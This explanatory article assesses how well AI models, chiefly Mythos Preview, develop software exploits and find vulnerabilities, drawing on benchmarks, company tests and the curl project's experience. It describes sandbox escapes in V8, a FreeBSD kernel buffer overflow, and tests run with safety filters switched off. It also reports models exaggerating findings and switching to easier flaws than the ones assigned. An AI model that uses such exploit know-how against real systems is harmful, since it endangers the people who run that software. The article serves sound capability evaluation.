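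The primitive works only inside the sandbox, so the attacker still needs a way out. The program's memory addresses are also randomized, as the Linux kernel's are, so the attacker has to locate the important parts before they can make the program jump to instructions of their choice. A benchmark that counts crashes, such as CyberGym, stops at the second of the five stages.

ExploitBench's grader is an ordinary program, not a language model. To check that an exploit can read memory, for example, the grader hides a random number there that the exploit must retrieve. It repeats each check three times with the memory rearranged, and gives credit only if the exploit succeeds every time. A model therefore can't pass by copying an address from somebody else's exploit.

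### Chrome's engine with its defences on

Lee and Brumley tested nine models on 41 patched V8 flaws. For each flaw, a model received a short description, the patch and V8's source code, but no separate example of an input that triggers the bug. It had three attempts of up to 300 turns (rounds of thinking and tool use). Every model used the same simple scaffold. The table gives the best of three attempts for Mythos Preview and three of the public models.

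| Flaws, out of 41, on which the model | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered the bug | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
| Built tools inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| Got outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Chose the next instruction | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Achieved ACE | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost per attempt | $204 | $51 | $28 | $30 |

The public models could often trigger a bug and build something from it, but nearly all of them failed to get past the sandbox. Mythos Preview got past it on about half the flaws, and then usually ran its own code. When it succeeded on a flaw, it typically did so in two of its three attempts. It also succeeded on several kinds of bug, including flaws in the compiler that translates JavaScript while a page runs. No public model built even a primitive from a compiler bug. The gap of 18 to 0 is too large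 to be explained by chance.

In a second round of three attempts at each flaw, the scaffold nudged each model with messages, for instance when it was about to give up early. Mythos Preview achieved ACE on 16 flaws in this round and on 21 across both rounds, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of these tests. GPT-5.5 also had a third round with Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, and achieved ACE on one flaw according to the preprint of 15 May, or two according to the leaderboard that Cheng and colleagues described a week later. In total, GPT-5.5 achieved ACE on one or two flaws with nine attempts at each, compared with 21 for Mythos Preview with six.

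Bugcrowd, a security company where Brumley works, announced that GPT-5.5 bypassed the V8 sandbox about half the time, but in the preprint it did so on at most two of 41 flaws. With Codex, GPT-5.5 did build tools *inside* the sandbox on 20 flaws, about half, so Bugcrowd may have confused the two stages.

These flaws are public, and people have written about how to exploit some of them, so a model could have learned useful techniques in training. At least one case is hard to explain that way. The public exploits for a 2023 flaw worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Cheng and colleagues quote Lee as saying he had privately discussed the same approach with the developer of an earlier exploit and that they had dismissed it as too complex.

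Lee, who has reported more than 20 browser vulnerabilities, read Mythos Preview's transcripts one by one. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* quotes him comparing the model to a "fairly competent" browser security researcher. That is high praise for software, but it does not place the model above the best people in the field.

ACE on this test amounts to control of a browser tab. An attacker would need at least one more exploit to reach the rest of the computer, because Chrome runs each page's process inside a second, outer sandbox. ExploitBench tests V8 outside the browser, so "defences on" refers only to V8's own defences.

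### Two bugs behind most of the Firefox exploits

Anthropic's most quoted figure comes from Firefox. In March, a month before the launch, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser. They then spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to exploit them and got only two working exploits, which they called crude. They said the gap between finding and exploiting flaws was unlikely to last very long.

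Anthropic then turned the experiment into a fixed test. It sorted the crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147 into 50 groups and gave each model five attempts per group, 250 in all. The model had to read a secret and copy it to another directory, which requires running code that a web page shouldn't be able to run. Carlini and colleagues reported in April that Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in another 29 attempts. Opus 4.6 again had two full successes. It gained at least partial control in 38 attempts (15.2%), according to *Firefox 147*, an online summary of the system card's charts.

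Anthropic found that almost all of the 181 exploits relied on the same two bugs. Each attempt started from a different group of crashes, but the model could look through the other groups, and it kept picking the two most promising bugs. The 72% success rate therefore mostly measures how reliably Mythos Preview can recognise and exploit those two bugs.

When Anthropic removed those two bugs and ran the test again, Mythos Preview still beat the older models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, and that one unreliably. Four to one is a real improvement, but much less dramatic than 181 to two. An attacker may not care much about the difference, since one bug they can exploit reliably is enough.

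The test also leaves out Firefox's process sandbox and other outer defences. Like the V8 test, it covers one step in an attack on a browser. Anthropic designed and ran the Firefox test and compared only its own models, so the results don't show how GPT-5.5 would have done.

### A wider range of software

ExploitGym has far more flaws, with 520 from ordinary programs, 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel. The ordinary programs come from 161 open-source projects, including FFmpeg and the encryption library OpenSSL. Wang and colleagues gave each model the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but withheld the patch. The model had one attempt of up to two hours to retrieve a secret it could reach only by running unauthorised code.

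Wang and colleagues first ran the test with standard protections off, then switched them on and repeated the tasks each model had solved. In the table, the first number is how many tasks the model solved with protections off, and the second is how many of those it solved again with them on.

| Software | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 107, then 25 | 71, then 10 | 38, then 2 | 12, then 0 |
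| V8 | 38, then 17 | 27, then 3 | 15, then 0 | 2, then 0 |
| Linux kernel | 12, then 3 | 22, then 8 | 1, then 1 | 1, then 0 |
| Total | 157, then 45 | 120, then 21 | 54, then 3 | 15, then 0 |

Anthropic usually compares Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6, which Mythos Preview beat by about ten to one in this test. But the best earlier model was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from early March, which solved 54 tasks and refused another 36 on safety grounds. Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.4 by about three to one with protections off and by 45 to 3 with them on, so it still outperformed every earlier model in the test.

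Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is smaller. Mythos Preview solved 66 tasks that GPT-5.5 missed, and GPT-5.5 solved 29 that Mythos Preview missed. That gap is unlikely to be chance, but the two models had different strengths. GPT-5.5 did better on the Linux kernel in both settings. The numbers are too small to prove that it is better at kernel exploits, but they are good evidence that Mythos Preview had no large lead there.

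Protections widened Mythos Preview's overall lead over GPT-5.5 from 1.3:1 to 2.1:1, and much of the increase came from V8. With V8's sandbox and address randomisation on, Mythos Preview repeated 17 of its exploits and GPT-5.5 repeated three. The sandbox also separated the two models in ExploitBench. Outside V8, Mythos Preview's total with protections on was 28 and GPT-5.5's was 18.

The gap almost disappears if one counts every secret the models retrieved, whichever flaw they used. Mythos Preview got 226 and GPT-5.5 got 210. Wang and colleagues counted an attempt as a success only if the model exploited the assigned flaw, which ruled out 69 of Mythos Preview's results and 90 of GPT-5.5's. In those cases, the model sometimes found an easier flaw nearby and switched to it, and sometimes abandoned the assigned flaw as useless and searched for another.

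The stricter count is the right measure of exploit development, because it shows whether a model can exploit a given flaw. The looser count is closer to an attacker's goal of getting in by any route. But ExploitGym uses old versions of software, in which a model may already know of other flaws, so the looser count partly measures memory.

Persistence explains some of the difference between models. Opus 4.7 solved seven tasks, fewer than Opus 4.6, because it often decided early that a flaw was unexploitable and stopped. Opus 4.6 kept trying but made no further progress after the first half hour, even when it had six hours. Mythos Preview was still producing new exploits after two hours, and its total hadn't levelled off by six. GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of tasks, so more time might have helped it too, but Wang and colleagues didn't test it with the longer limit.

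All these scores come from models with their cyber safeguards off. When Wang and colleagues restored OpenAI's standard filters and used ordinary prompts, GPT-5.5 built no exploits. The filters usually stopped it before it had used any tools.

### Twelve smart contracts

Exploiting smart contracts takes different skills, because an attacker usually uses a mistake in the contract's rules instead of corrupting memory. In the newest version of SCONE-bench, a model gets the code of twelve contracts that thieves attacked in 2026 and must find the flaw and steal the money in a simulation. All the attacks became public after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised them.

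Mythos Preview broke all twelve contracts within eight attempts at each and took $35 million in simulated money. Cheng and colleagues report that this was about 75% more than the next-best model, which took around $20 million. Opus 4.7 was the only other model to exploit a contract called Truebit, and only Mythos Preview exploited one called Makina. With so few contracts, a single large one can change the total by millions, so the total depends as much on which contracts a model broke as on how many.

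Anthropic compared only its own models here, and Mythos Preview's 75% lead looks small against their recent trend. Cheng and colleagues calculated that the money Anthropic's models took from contracts had been doubling every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. At that pace, a 75% lead equals about two and a half weeks of progress. The result confirms that Mythos Preview is very good at attacking contracts, but it is the weakest evidence of a leap.

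It may also distort Epoch's index slightly. Epoch AI took Mythos Preview's perfect score from Anthropic's remark about these contracts, while most of the other models' scores appear to come from a chart covering a larger set. If so, the index compares results on different contracts.

### Who ran the trials

Anthropic ran the Firefox and smart-contract tests by itself. The university researchers designed the ExploitGym benchmark, but Anthropic ran the attempts by Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. ExploitGym's co-authors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so Anthropic's main competitors had a chance to object to the method.

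ExploitGym creates a new secret for each target, so a model can't pass by making one up. The count of 226 retrieved secrets is therefore fairly reliable. The count of 157 successes also depends on Claude's judgement of which flaw each exploit used. About five of those judgements would be wrong at the error rate found in the check against human reviewers, too few to affect the comparison much.

Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions, although Cheng and colleagues wrote that every model had identical prompts. The file's effect would have to be very large to explain Mythos Preview's lead of 45 to 3 over GPT-5.4.

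The two sides disagree about who ran the Claude models on ExploitBench. Cheng and colleagues say that Anthropic ran them, then sent all the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. Lee and Brumley say in their ethics statement that Anthropic supplied credits but had no involvement in the measurements. In their preprint, the Claude models made five attempts at each flaw and the others made three, which fits Anthropic's version better because it suggests that somebody collected the Claude results separately.

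Lee and Brumley used the three lowest-numbered of the five attempts rather than picking the best three. They later searched for cheating and found 429 exploits that contained fixed addresses, but none of those exploits had earned credit. The search covered 615 of the 1,107 attempts in the main comparison, and they don't say whether those included Mythos Preview's.

Lee's reading of the transcripts is the best independent check on Mythos Preview's results. Outsiders can't repeat it, because Lee and Brumley published transcripts only for the public models. It is also a weaker check than running the model, since Lee saw only the attempts that Anthropic handed over. Still, the grader uses a new random challenge each time, so a false success is unlikely to happen by accident.

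### What a bigger budget might buy

Mythos Preview is expensive to run. The Decoder reported that a full run of ExploitBench cost about $36,428 with Mythos Preview and $3,075 with GPT-5.5 in Codex, and suggested that OpenAI could close the performance gap by spending more on computing. The $36,428 figure matches the nudged round. Without nudging, Mythos Preview cost about $25,000 for 123 attempts, or $1,400 for each flaw on which it achieved ACE. GPT-5.5 in Codex cost about $1,500 for each of the two flaws on which it did so.

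The models therefore cost about the same per exploited flaw. Google's bounty programme offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of such a flaw, far more than either model costs per flaw. But spending twelve times as much on GPT-5.5 wouldn't necessarily produce twelve times as many exploits, because it probably exploited the easiest flaws first. On the one flaw that both models exploited in the preprint, Mythos Preview succeeded in all three attempts, at a typical cost of $43.

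Extra effort did help GPT-5.5 on the lower rungs. Nudging raised the number of flaws on which it built tools inside the sandbox from 13 to 22, but the number on which it escaped fell from two to one. Lee and Brumley also noted that the public models' failures didn't cluster at the 300-turn limit, as they would have if the models had run out of turns. Both findings suggest that the public models failed to escape the sandbox more for lack of skill than for lack of budget. Nobody has reported the obvious test, which is to run GPT-5.5 on the same budget as Mythos Preview and count the exploits.

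To compare models fairly, ExploitBench limits turns and gives every model the same scaffold, while ExploitGym limits hours and lets each model use the scaffold its developer recommends. Mythos Preview came first on both, so neither the type of limit nor the choice of scaffold is likely to explain its lead.

### How far the advance reaches

Epoch's finding of a large jump over earlier models holds despite these objections. Epoch also claims that Mythos Preview was "much better than GPT-5.5", which is right for V8 with its defences on but too broad for exploit development in general. Mythos Preview had a moderate lead on ordinary programs and no lead on the Linux kernel.

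Apart from SCONE-bench, the benchmarks hand the model a flaw, so they are a better guide to attacks on N-days than to zero-day attacks.

Mythos Preview's advance extends beyond browsers, kernels and smart contracts to the ordinary C and C++ programs in ExploitGym. Wang and colleagues didn't test Windows, iOS or Android, or the applications that run on them. Anthropic has since tried the model on patches for the Windows kernel, whose source code is secret, though its own researchers again ran the test. The AI Security Institute's independent tests also show progress in attacking simulated networks, but those attacks rely partly on stolen passwords and badly configured machines.

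Outside testers found that an early version of Mythos Preview was very good at escaping sandboxes with known flaws or bad settings. But Anthropic reported that the model found no new way out of a properly configured, fully patched sandbox. The stronger April version may do better.

An exploit that works in a laboratory also isn't necessarily a usable attack. Lee and Brumley didn't test whether the model could write a useful payload, avoid security software, keep its access or cope with an unknown version of the target. In April, Carlini and colleagues described the closest thing to a complete browser attack, a web page that could write to the operating system's kernel when somebody visited it. Mythos Preview found the first part by itself, but Anthropic's researchers worked with it on the rest. They withheld the details because the flaws were unpatched.

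## Could earlier or cheaper models have found the same bugs?

People who doubt that Mythos Preview was a leap in vulnerability discovery argue that older or cheaper models could have found the bugs Anthropic presented in April. Several security companies tested this after the launch, and their results seem to contradict one another. Much of the contradiction comes from differences in how far each company narrowed the search before the model started.

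### The FreeBSD flaw

Most of these tests used CVE-2026-4747, the FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found and exploited. FreeBSD machines can share files over a network, and an optional part of the kernel checks a signature on each packet that arrives. For this check, the code copied part of the packet into a 128-byte buffer, where other information took up 32 bytes and left 96. A sender could supply as many as 400 bytes, and the code never checked whether they would fit. Up to 304 extra bytes could overwrite whatever the kernel had stored next to the buffer.

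FreeBSD's (2026) advisory, issued with the patch on 26 March, credits "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic". markj (2026) fixed the bug in *rpcsec_gss* by adding a check that the data fits, and noted that an attacker wouldn't have to log in first. One paragraph of the advisory agrees, but the next limits attacks on the kernel to authenticated users. Machines that hadn't loaded the optional module were safe either way.

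The exploit that Davi Ottenheimer attributed to Calif.io and the older Opus 4.6 does predate the launch. Calif's original account, *MAD Bugs* (2026), dates it to 29 March but names the model only as "Claude". In August, Calif's *The Taking of FreeBSD One Two Three* (2026) identified Opus 4.6 as the model behind a different piece of FreeBSD work that March, so Ottenheimer was probably right about the model.

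The exploit took about eight hours and 44 prompts from a person, including some to correct the test setup, one to point out a protection that FreeBSD lacked, and one to have Claude read a different working exploit for ideas. Calif also mentions that somebody had privately shared an exploit for the same flaw with the group, but doesn't say when. Calif started from the advisory, so the episode can't show whether an older model would have found the flaw.

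### Recognising a flaw when shown it

In AISLE's experiment, Stanislav Fort tested whether cheap models could find the FreeBSD overflow. He gave eight models only the faulty function, explained that it handled network data whose length the sender controlled, and asked them to look for security problems. Each model answered in a single reply without tools. All eight found the overflow. The smallest, which uses 3.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for each token, cost $0.11 per million tokens.

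The 27-year-old OpenBSD bug was much harder, because a model has to notice that the numbering of the data can wrap around. Of the eight models, only GPT-OSS-120b explained the whole bug, and its suggested fix was essentially the one OpenBSD had adopted. Kimi K2 came close. Qwen3 32B, which had judged the FreeBSD flaw correctly, called the OpenBSD code "robust".

Fort also asked the models how an attacker could exploit the FreeBSD flaw, after telling them which protections were missing. They gave sensible general answers. But the full attack needs more data than fits in the overflow, and none of their answers included Mythos Preview's way around that. Some included other solutions, which Fort didn't test. He concluded that the ability to invent such a method may be what distinguishes a model of Mythos Preview's class.

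The eight-out-of-eight result is weaker than it looks, because a model that calls every function vulnerable would also get it right. To test whether the models could tell good code from bad, Fort gave six of them both the faulty function and the repaired one, three times each. They found the flaw in the faulty version every time, but in 12 of 18 attempts on the repaired version they reported a flaw that no longer existed. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time, and several of the others gave incorrect reasons why the new check wouldn't work. Fort thought his prompt had probably encouraged the models to find something.

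False alarms matter little when a model checks one function, but a kernel has many functions and very few serious flaws. Suppose ten of 100,000 functions are dangerous. A model that catches all ten and wrongly flags 1% of the others will produce about 1,010 reports, of which about 1,000 will be wrong. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, about 10,000 reports will be wrong. The rate in Fort's test was two thirds, though that probably overstates the problem, since newly patched code looks very much like code with the flaw.

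Fort had picked out the function, so the models didn't have to search for it. He argued that a well-designed system could narrow the search without a person's help.

### AISLE's scan of a whole kernel

AISLE then built a simple scanner, nano-analyzer, to test that idea. It goes through every file in a codebase in three stages. A cheap model first writes a short briefing on the file, including where outside data enters it. The model then looks for flaws, using prompts with examples of common C and C++ mistakes. Finally, it reviews each suspected flaw several times and can search the rest of the code for evidence. The model never runs the program or chooses where to look next.

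AISLE first tried the scanner on the 1,653-line file that had contained the FreeBSD flaw, running six models three times each. GPT-OSS-120b and the full-sized GPT-5.4 found the flaw every time, and the others found it once or twice. On the repaired file, the models reported the old flaw only once in 18 runs. The clearest comparison is GPT-OSS-20b, the 3.6-billion-parameter model, which was wrong about the repaired function all three times Fort simply asked it but right all three times inside the scanner.

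This is the best evidence for Fort's claim that the system around a model can make up for the model's weaknesses. However, AISLE built the scanner after the flaw became public and knew which mistake it was hoping to catch. Its test also checked only whether the models reported that flaw in the repaired file, so it is poor evidence about how many other false alarms they raised. The scanner reliably detected only a handful of 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE had found earlier with its full system.

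The scan of the whole kernel is a better test because nobody told the model where to look. AISLE ran GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time, over roughly 35,000 FreeBSD files containing 7.5 million lines of code. In ten hours it flagged hundreds of suspected flaws. AISLE sorted them by the scanner's confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of more capable coding assistants. Some were real. FreeBSD's maintainer for network file sharing confirmed one, which existed because a 2017 fix had never been applied to that code. Another was a memory error about 26 years old, which FreeBSD's security team was still investigating when AISLE published. This scan, a similar one of OpenBSD and all the test runs cost under $100 in total.

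AISLE therefore showed that a very cheap model can find real, unreported bugs in a large codebase if people check the top candidates. It didn't show that the model would have found bugs as serious as the ones Anthropic found. AISLE wrote that scanning any directory containing the faulty file would give the same result as scanning that file. This is true of the scanner's first output, but AISLE examined only the top 30 to 40 candidates, and nobody knows whether the famous flaw would have ranked among them.

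### Two tests on whole files

Two other companies gave older models the files that had contained the bugs Anthropic had found. Semgrep, which makes code-scanning software, found that the models mostly failed to spot the bugs, but Vidoc Security, which also sells AI security tools, found that they often succeeded.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus. Each model had eight attempts at the FreeBSD file and eight at the OpenBSD file, with little more than an instruction to find the vulnerability. Semgrep then repeated the test with only the faulty function.

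Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* used Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 inside opencode, a free coding agent, with three attempts at each bug. Before searching, the model planned how to divide the file into chunks. A separate copy of the model then examined each chunk and could read other files to check suspected bugs.

| Test | Opus 4.6, FreeBSD | GPT-5.4, FreeBSD | Opus 4.6, OpenBSD | GPT-5.4, OpenBSD |
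|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, whole file | 0 of 8 as the main finding, 7 of 8 as a later one | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 as the main finding, 2 of 8 as a later one |
| Semgrep, function only | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | All three parts of the bug in 1 of 8, two parts in 7 | Two parts in 6 of 8, one part in 2 |
| Vidoc Security, file in chunks | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Chunking explains most of the difference. Vidoc Security's model split the FreeBSD file into 42 pieces, one of which was the faulty 58-line function. The copy that examined that piece had nearly the same task as a model in Semgrep's function-only test, where Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also succeeded every time. The important difference is that Vidoc's model split the file itself, without being told where the flaw was. Splitting the file ensures that every part is examined, whereas a model given the whole file and one prompt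 tends to settle on the first suspicious thing it finds.

The prompts and the scoring also differed. Vidoc Security asked for concrete problems backed by evidence and let the model investigate. Semgrep scored the model on its main finding. In seven of eight attempts at the FreeBSD file, Opus 4.6 first reported a wrong finding, then corrected itself and named the right function. Semgrep counted these attempts as near misses, but a researcher who followed up every suspicion would have found the flaw. Semgrep's top grade for FreeBSD also required the exact size of the overflow, which depends on a limit set elsewhere in the code. No model earned that grade, even when shown the function.

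Semgrep wrote that none of the models found the bugs "without extremely revealing hints". That is too strong for the FreeBSD flaw, since GPT-5.4 identified the right function and part of the mechanism in two of its eight whole-file attempts. If each attempt has a one in four chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 94% chance of at least one success. Anthropic's method also relied on many attempts. But GPT-5.4 identified the wrong code in its other six attempts, so ten attempts would also produce about seven or eight wrong answers that someone would have to reject.

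Opus 4.6 failed to find the OpenBSD bug in all eight attempts with the whole file, so more attempts might not have helped. When given only the function, it usually missed the wraparound. It succeeded in all three of Vidoc Security's attempts, probably because it could examine each chunk closely and read the surrounding code, though Vidoc may also have been more generous in judging what counted as the same bug. GPT-5.4 failed three times in that test, which suggests that chunking isn't enough for every model.

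Different models also did better on different bugs. Qwen 3.6-plus mentioned the right OpenBSD function in all eight whole-file attempts, usually as a secondary finding, while Opus 4.6 never did. On FreeBSD, Opus 4.6 did far better than Qwen. Semgrep therefore recommended using several models. It also recommended using conventional software to pick out suspicious code before a model examines it, an approach in which it has a commercial interest.

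Vidoc Security tried three more of Anthropic's published bugs. Both models reproduced a certificate-checking flaw in the cryptography library Botan in all three attempts. This is a logic bug, so older models' success isn't limited to memory errors. But the prompt named a second file to check, and Vidoc Security's account of how it avoided giving hints covers only the choice of line numbers. Neither model fully reproduced the bugs in FFmpeg or wolfSSL, another cryptography library. In the closest attempt on wolfSSL, the model found that a check was missing in the right place but was wrong about which check it was and what the consequences were.

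These results suggest that Opus 4.6 could have found three of Anthropic's five bugs if somebody had given it the right file, which weakens the claim that only Mythos Preview could find them. But both companies chose files they knew contained a serious bug, and Vidoc Security didn't report how many false alarms the copies working on the other chunks raised. Its method cost up to $30 a file, so covering all 35,000 files in AISLE's FreeBSD scan could cost about $1 million. Someone searching for unknown bugs would therefore need a good way to choose among files.

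### Unknown bugs that older models found

Searches that began without a known answer avoid the problem of hindsight, and some had succeeded before Anthropic launched Mythos Preview. AISLE had been using a range of models to hunt for bugs since mid-2025. Fort counted more than 180 CVEs in over 30 projects, including 15 in OpenSSL, the encryption library that much of the internet depends on. AISLE had found all twelve flaws fixed in one OpenSSL security release. Some had been in the code for more than 25 years, and one had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

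AISLE was finding old, serious bugs in heavily examined code before Mythos Preview. Its system combines several models with expert staff, so its record doesn't show how much any one model contributed. But Fort said Anthropic's models hadn't consistently beaten the alternatives on the tasks AISLE cared about most.

Calif's other work in March is more direct evidence about Opus 4.6. The group had more than 25 copies of Claude Sonnet audit at least 35 FreeBSD kernel files, and Opus 4.6 checked what they found. The audit produced 39 findings that Calif called confirmed. Calif turned three of them into working exploits that let an attacker take full control of a machine over the network without logging in, the same outcome as in Anthropic's showcase. When it published the exploits in August, Calif regarded the work as a record of what models that were by then outdated could do.

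There are reasons not to treat the two discoveries as equal. According to Calif, all three exploits attack a single network service, and FreeBSD decided to document the danger instead of fixing it. People at Calif also steered the work, and the group published it months after Mythos Preview came out. Even so, older Claude models had found new ways to take complete control of FreeBSD in the month before the launch. This is the sceptics' best evidence that an older model could make such discoveries.

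A fair comparison would give Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview the same untouched codebase, the same scaffold and the same budget, then count the serious flaws each one found. Anthropic had used its scaffold with earlier models, but hasn't published such a comparison for OpenBSD or FreeBSD. Its OSS-Fuzz test comes closest, and there Mythos Preview produced a little over twice as many basic crashes.

### Better per attempt, but not always per dollar

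XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration tests, compared the models on a benchmark of old versions of open-source web applications with known vulnerabilities. A model can take up to 80 actions, such as running a script, and passes only if it finds the flaw and demonstrates a way to exploit it. XBOW published its results on 12 May, about two months after Anthropic invited it to try Mythos Preview, so at least some of its testing may have used the early version.

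*Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models could also read the application's source code. How much this raises the success rate depends on how often Opus 4.6 failed. If Opus 4.6 missed 20 flaws out of 100, for instance, a 42% cut would leave about 12 misses, and the success rate would rise from 80% to about 88%. The gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 was smaller.

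The larger improvement with source code fits XBOW's impression that Mythos Preview was even better at reading code than at writing it. One tester said the model came closer than any earlier one to being able to "just go and find something". In tests on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, it found more real bugs than earlier models and raised fewer false alarms. It also found real flaws in the V8 sandbox, where earlier methods had produced many reports but no real flaws. Ziegler gave no figures for the browser work, but it is still the best outside evidence that the model is better at finding bugs in the kind of software Anthropic had emphasised, and XBOW also tests competing models.

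XBOW was less impressed with the model's judgement. Mythos Preview rejected false positives better than many of its predecessors, but sometimes threw out real flaws because the evidence didn't meet its criteria exactly. It also exaggerated the practical importance of some findings. On a test of whether scripts were safe to run against a live website, it was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview tended to apply the rules literally, whereas Opus 4.6 followed their purpose.

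Mythos Preview's lead also shrank once XBOW took cost into account. It needed fewer tokens than any other model to find a flaw, but its tokens cost five times as much as an Opus model's. At equal estimated cost it was "not best-in-class". Ziegler thought it was often better to let GPT-5.5 work for longer than to pay for a short run of Mythos Preview. XBOW profits if customers believe that a model needs a system like its own around it, but that gives it no obvious reason to prefer GPT-5.5.

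A weaker model can have a better chance of finding a flaw for the same money, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose Opus 4.6 misses a flaw half the time and Mythos Preview misses it 29% of the time, a 42% reduction. If every attempt uses the same number of tokens, five attempts with Opus 4.6 cost as much as one with Mythos Preview. If the attempts were independent, all five would miss the flaw only about 3% of the time.

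Real attempts aren't independent, however. A model that missed a flaw through bad luck may find it on the next try, but one that doesn't understand the code will keep missing it, as Opus 4.6 did with the whole OpenBSD file. Extra attempts therefore help most with flaws that a cheap model finds occasionally, while a stronger model is worth its price for flaws that the cheap one never finds. XBOW's results suggest that flaws a cheap model finds occasionally were common in its collection of web applications, but we can't infer from them how common such flaws are in operating systems and browsers.

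### One flaw in curl

The sceptics' most quotable result comes from the curl project. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, accepted Anthropic's offer of access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation. The access never arrived, so someone who already had it scanned curl for him and sent him a report on 6 May. Stenberg described the outcome five days later in a blog post, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026).

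The report covered about 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one and rated it low severity. Three were false positives describing behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the fifth was a bug but not a vulnerability. Epoch AI counted four false positives, presumably including that bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs that it didn't present as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg said barely any were mistaken.

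Over the previous eight to ten months, the AI tools AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security had already searched curl's code, leading to 200 to 300 bug fixes and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos Preview was "primarily marketing". He saw no sign that it found more problems than those tools, or more advanced ones, though he said it might be slightly better. He also acknowledged that the earlier tools had more bugs to find, and easier ones, and that curl was only one project.

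Many people replied that curl is one of the most carefully audited programs in the world, so a single flaw was a respectable result. The Mythos report had predicted that there would be little to find in the most used parts of the code. Stenberg answered in *The pressure* (2026) that curl's condition came from decades of work, and that plenty of security problems remained.

Later discoveries proved him right. AISLE (2026) reported that curl's next release, in June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities, the most ever in one release. AISLE had found six of them, including the oldest flaw ever reported in curl, which the Mythos scan must have missed. Three of the six were memory-handling errors, according to SecurityWeek (2026), while the Mythos scan had found no flaws of that type. AISLE was not surprised that Mythos Preview had found only one vulnerability.

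The code therefore had far more flaws than the May scan implied. But the comparison is between one scan, of unknown length and cost, and months of work by many researchers. AISLE attributed the surge in reports before the June release to Stenberg's post, which had encouraged people to look. A longer search with Mythos Preview might have found many of the same flaws. The curl case is good evidence that one pass with the model can miss a lot, but weaker evidence that older models are equally good.

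In October, Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that curl was bringing its next release forward because of a flaw it had rated high severity, the first since 2023. The flaw could make curl keep using a piece of memory after releasing it, and a malicious server might then fill that memory with its own data. In theory, this allowed the server to run code on the user's machine, but in *A UAF turned RCE*, Stenberg (2026) thought a successful attack would be extremely difficult and a crash much more likely.

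Luna Tong, an Anthropic employee, had found this flaw with OSS Scanner, the company's new service for checking open-source projects. AISLE and others had been examining curl for months by then. On the day of the release, *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) credited AISLE, which uses a mixture of models and experts, with 35 published curl vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person had ever found. However, Anthropic's tool had found the worst flaw.

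OSS Scanner was less impressive the following month, when it reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl at once. Stenberg recounted in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers accepted five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one was so wrong that following the advice in it would have created the vulnerability it described. The project had recently become stricter about what it called a vulnerability, which accounts for some of the rejections. Stenberg didn't think Anthropic had said exactly which model the scanner uses, so neither the October discovery nor the November list can establish how good Mythos Preview is.

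## Was the surge in reported vulnerabilities due to the model or the money?

The curl scans concern one unusually well-audited project. For a wider view, Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity CVEs that 21 large organisations published each month. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and 262% above it in May. Epoch said this looked like a smoking gun, but didn't treat it as proof that the model was better at finding flaws, because the money behind Glasswing could also explain the rise.

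### How a flaw reaches the chart

A CVE usually begins when someone privately reports a flaw to the people responsible for the software. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), typically the company that makes the product, then decides whether the flaw deserves a record and, if so, assigns it a number and publishes the record. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* describes this as a human process, in which people argue over what counts as a vulnerability and can handle a limited number of reports.

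The dataset behind the chart, Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), dates each flaw by when its record was published, not when it was found. The usual convention, which Anthropic follows, is to keep a flaw private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner. A flaw that a Glasswing member found in late April might therefore not appear until July, so the April and May figures undercount the flaws found in those months.

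The missing flaws show up in later months and don't raise the earlier totals. For example, October's total was 17,004 CVEs of all severities in Epoch AI's data of 21 November and 17,001 two weeks later. Severity ratings change more. Epoch AI (2026) reported that revisions had raised the number of serious CVEs in the 21 organisations' busiest month before the Mythos announcement from about 440 to about 490.

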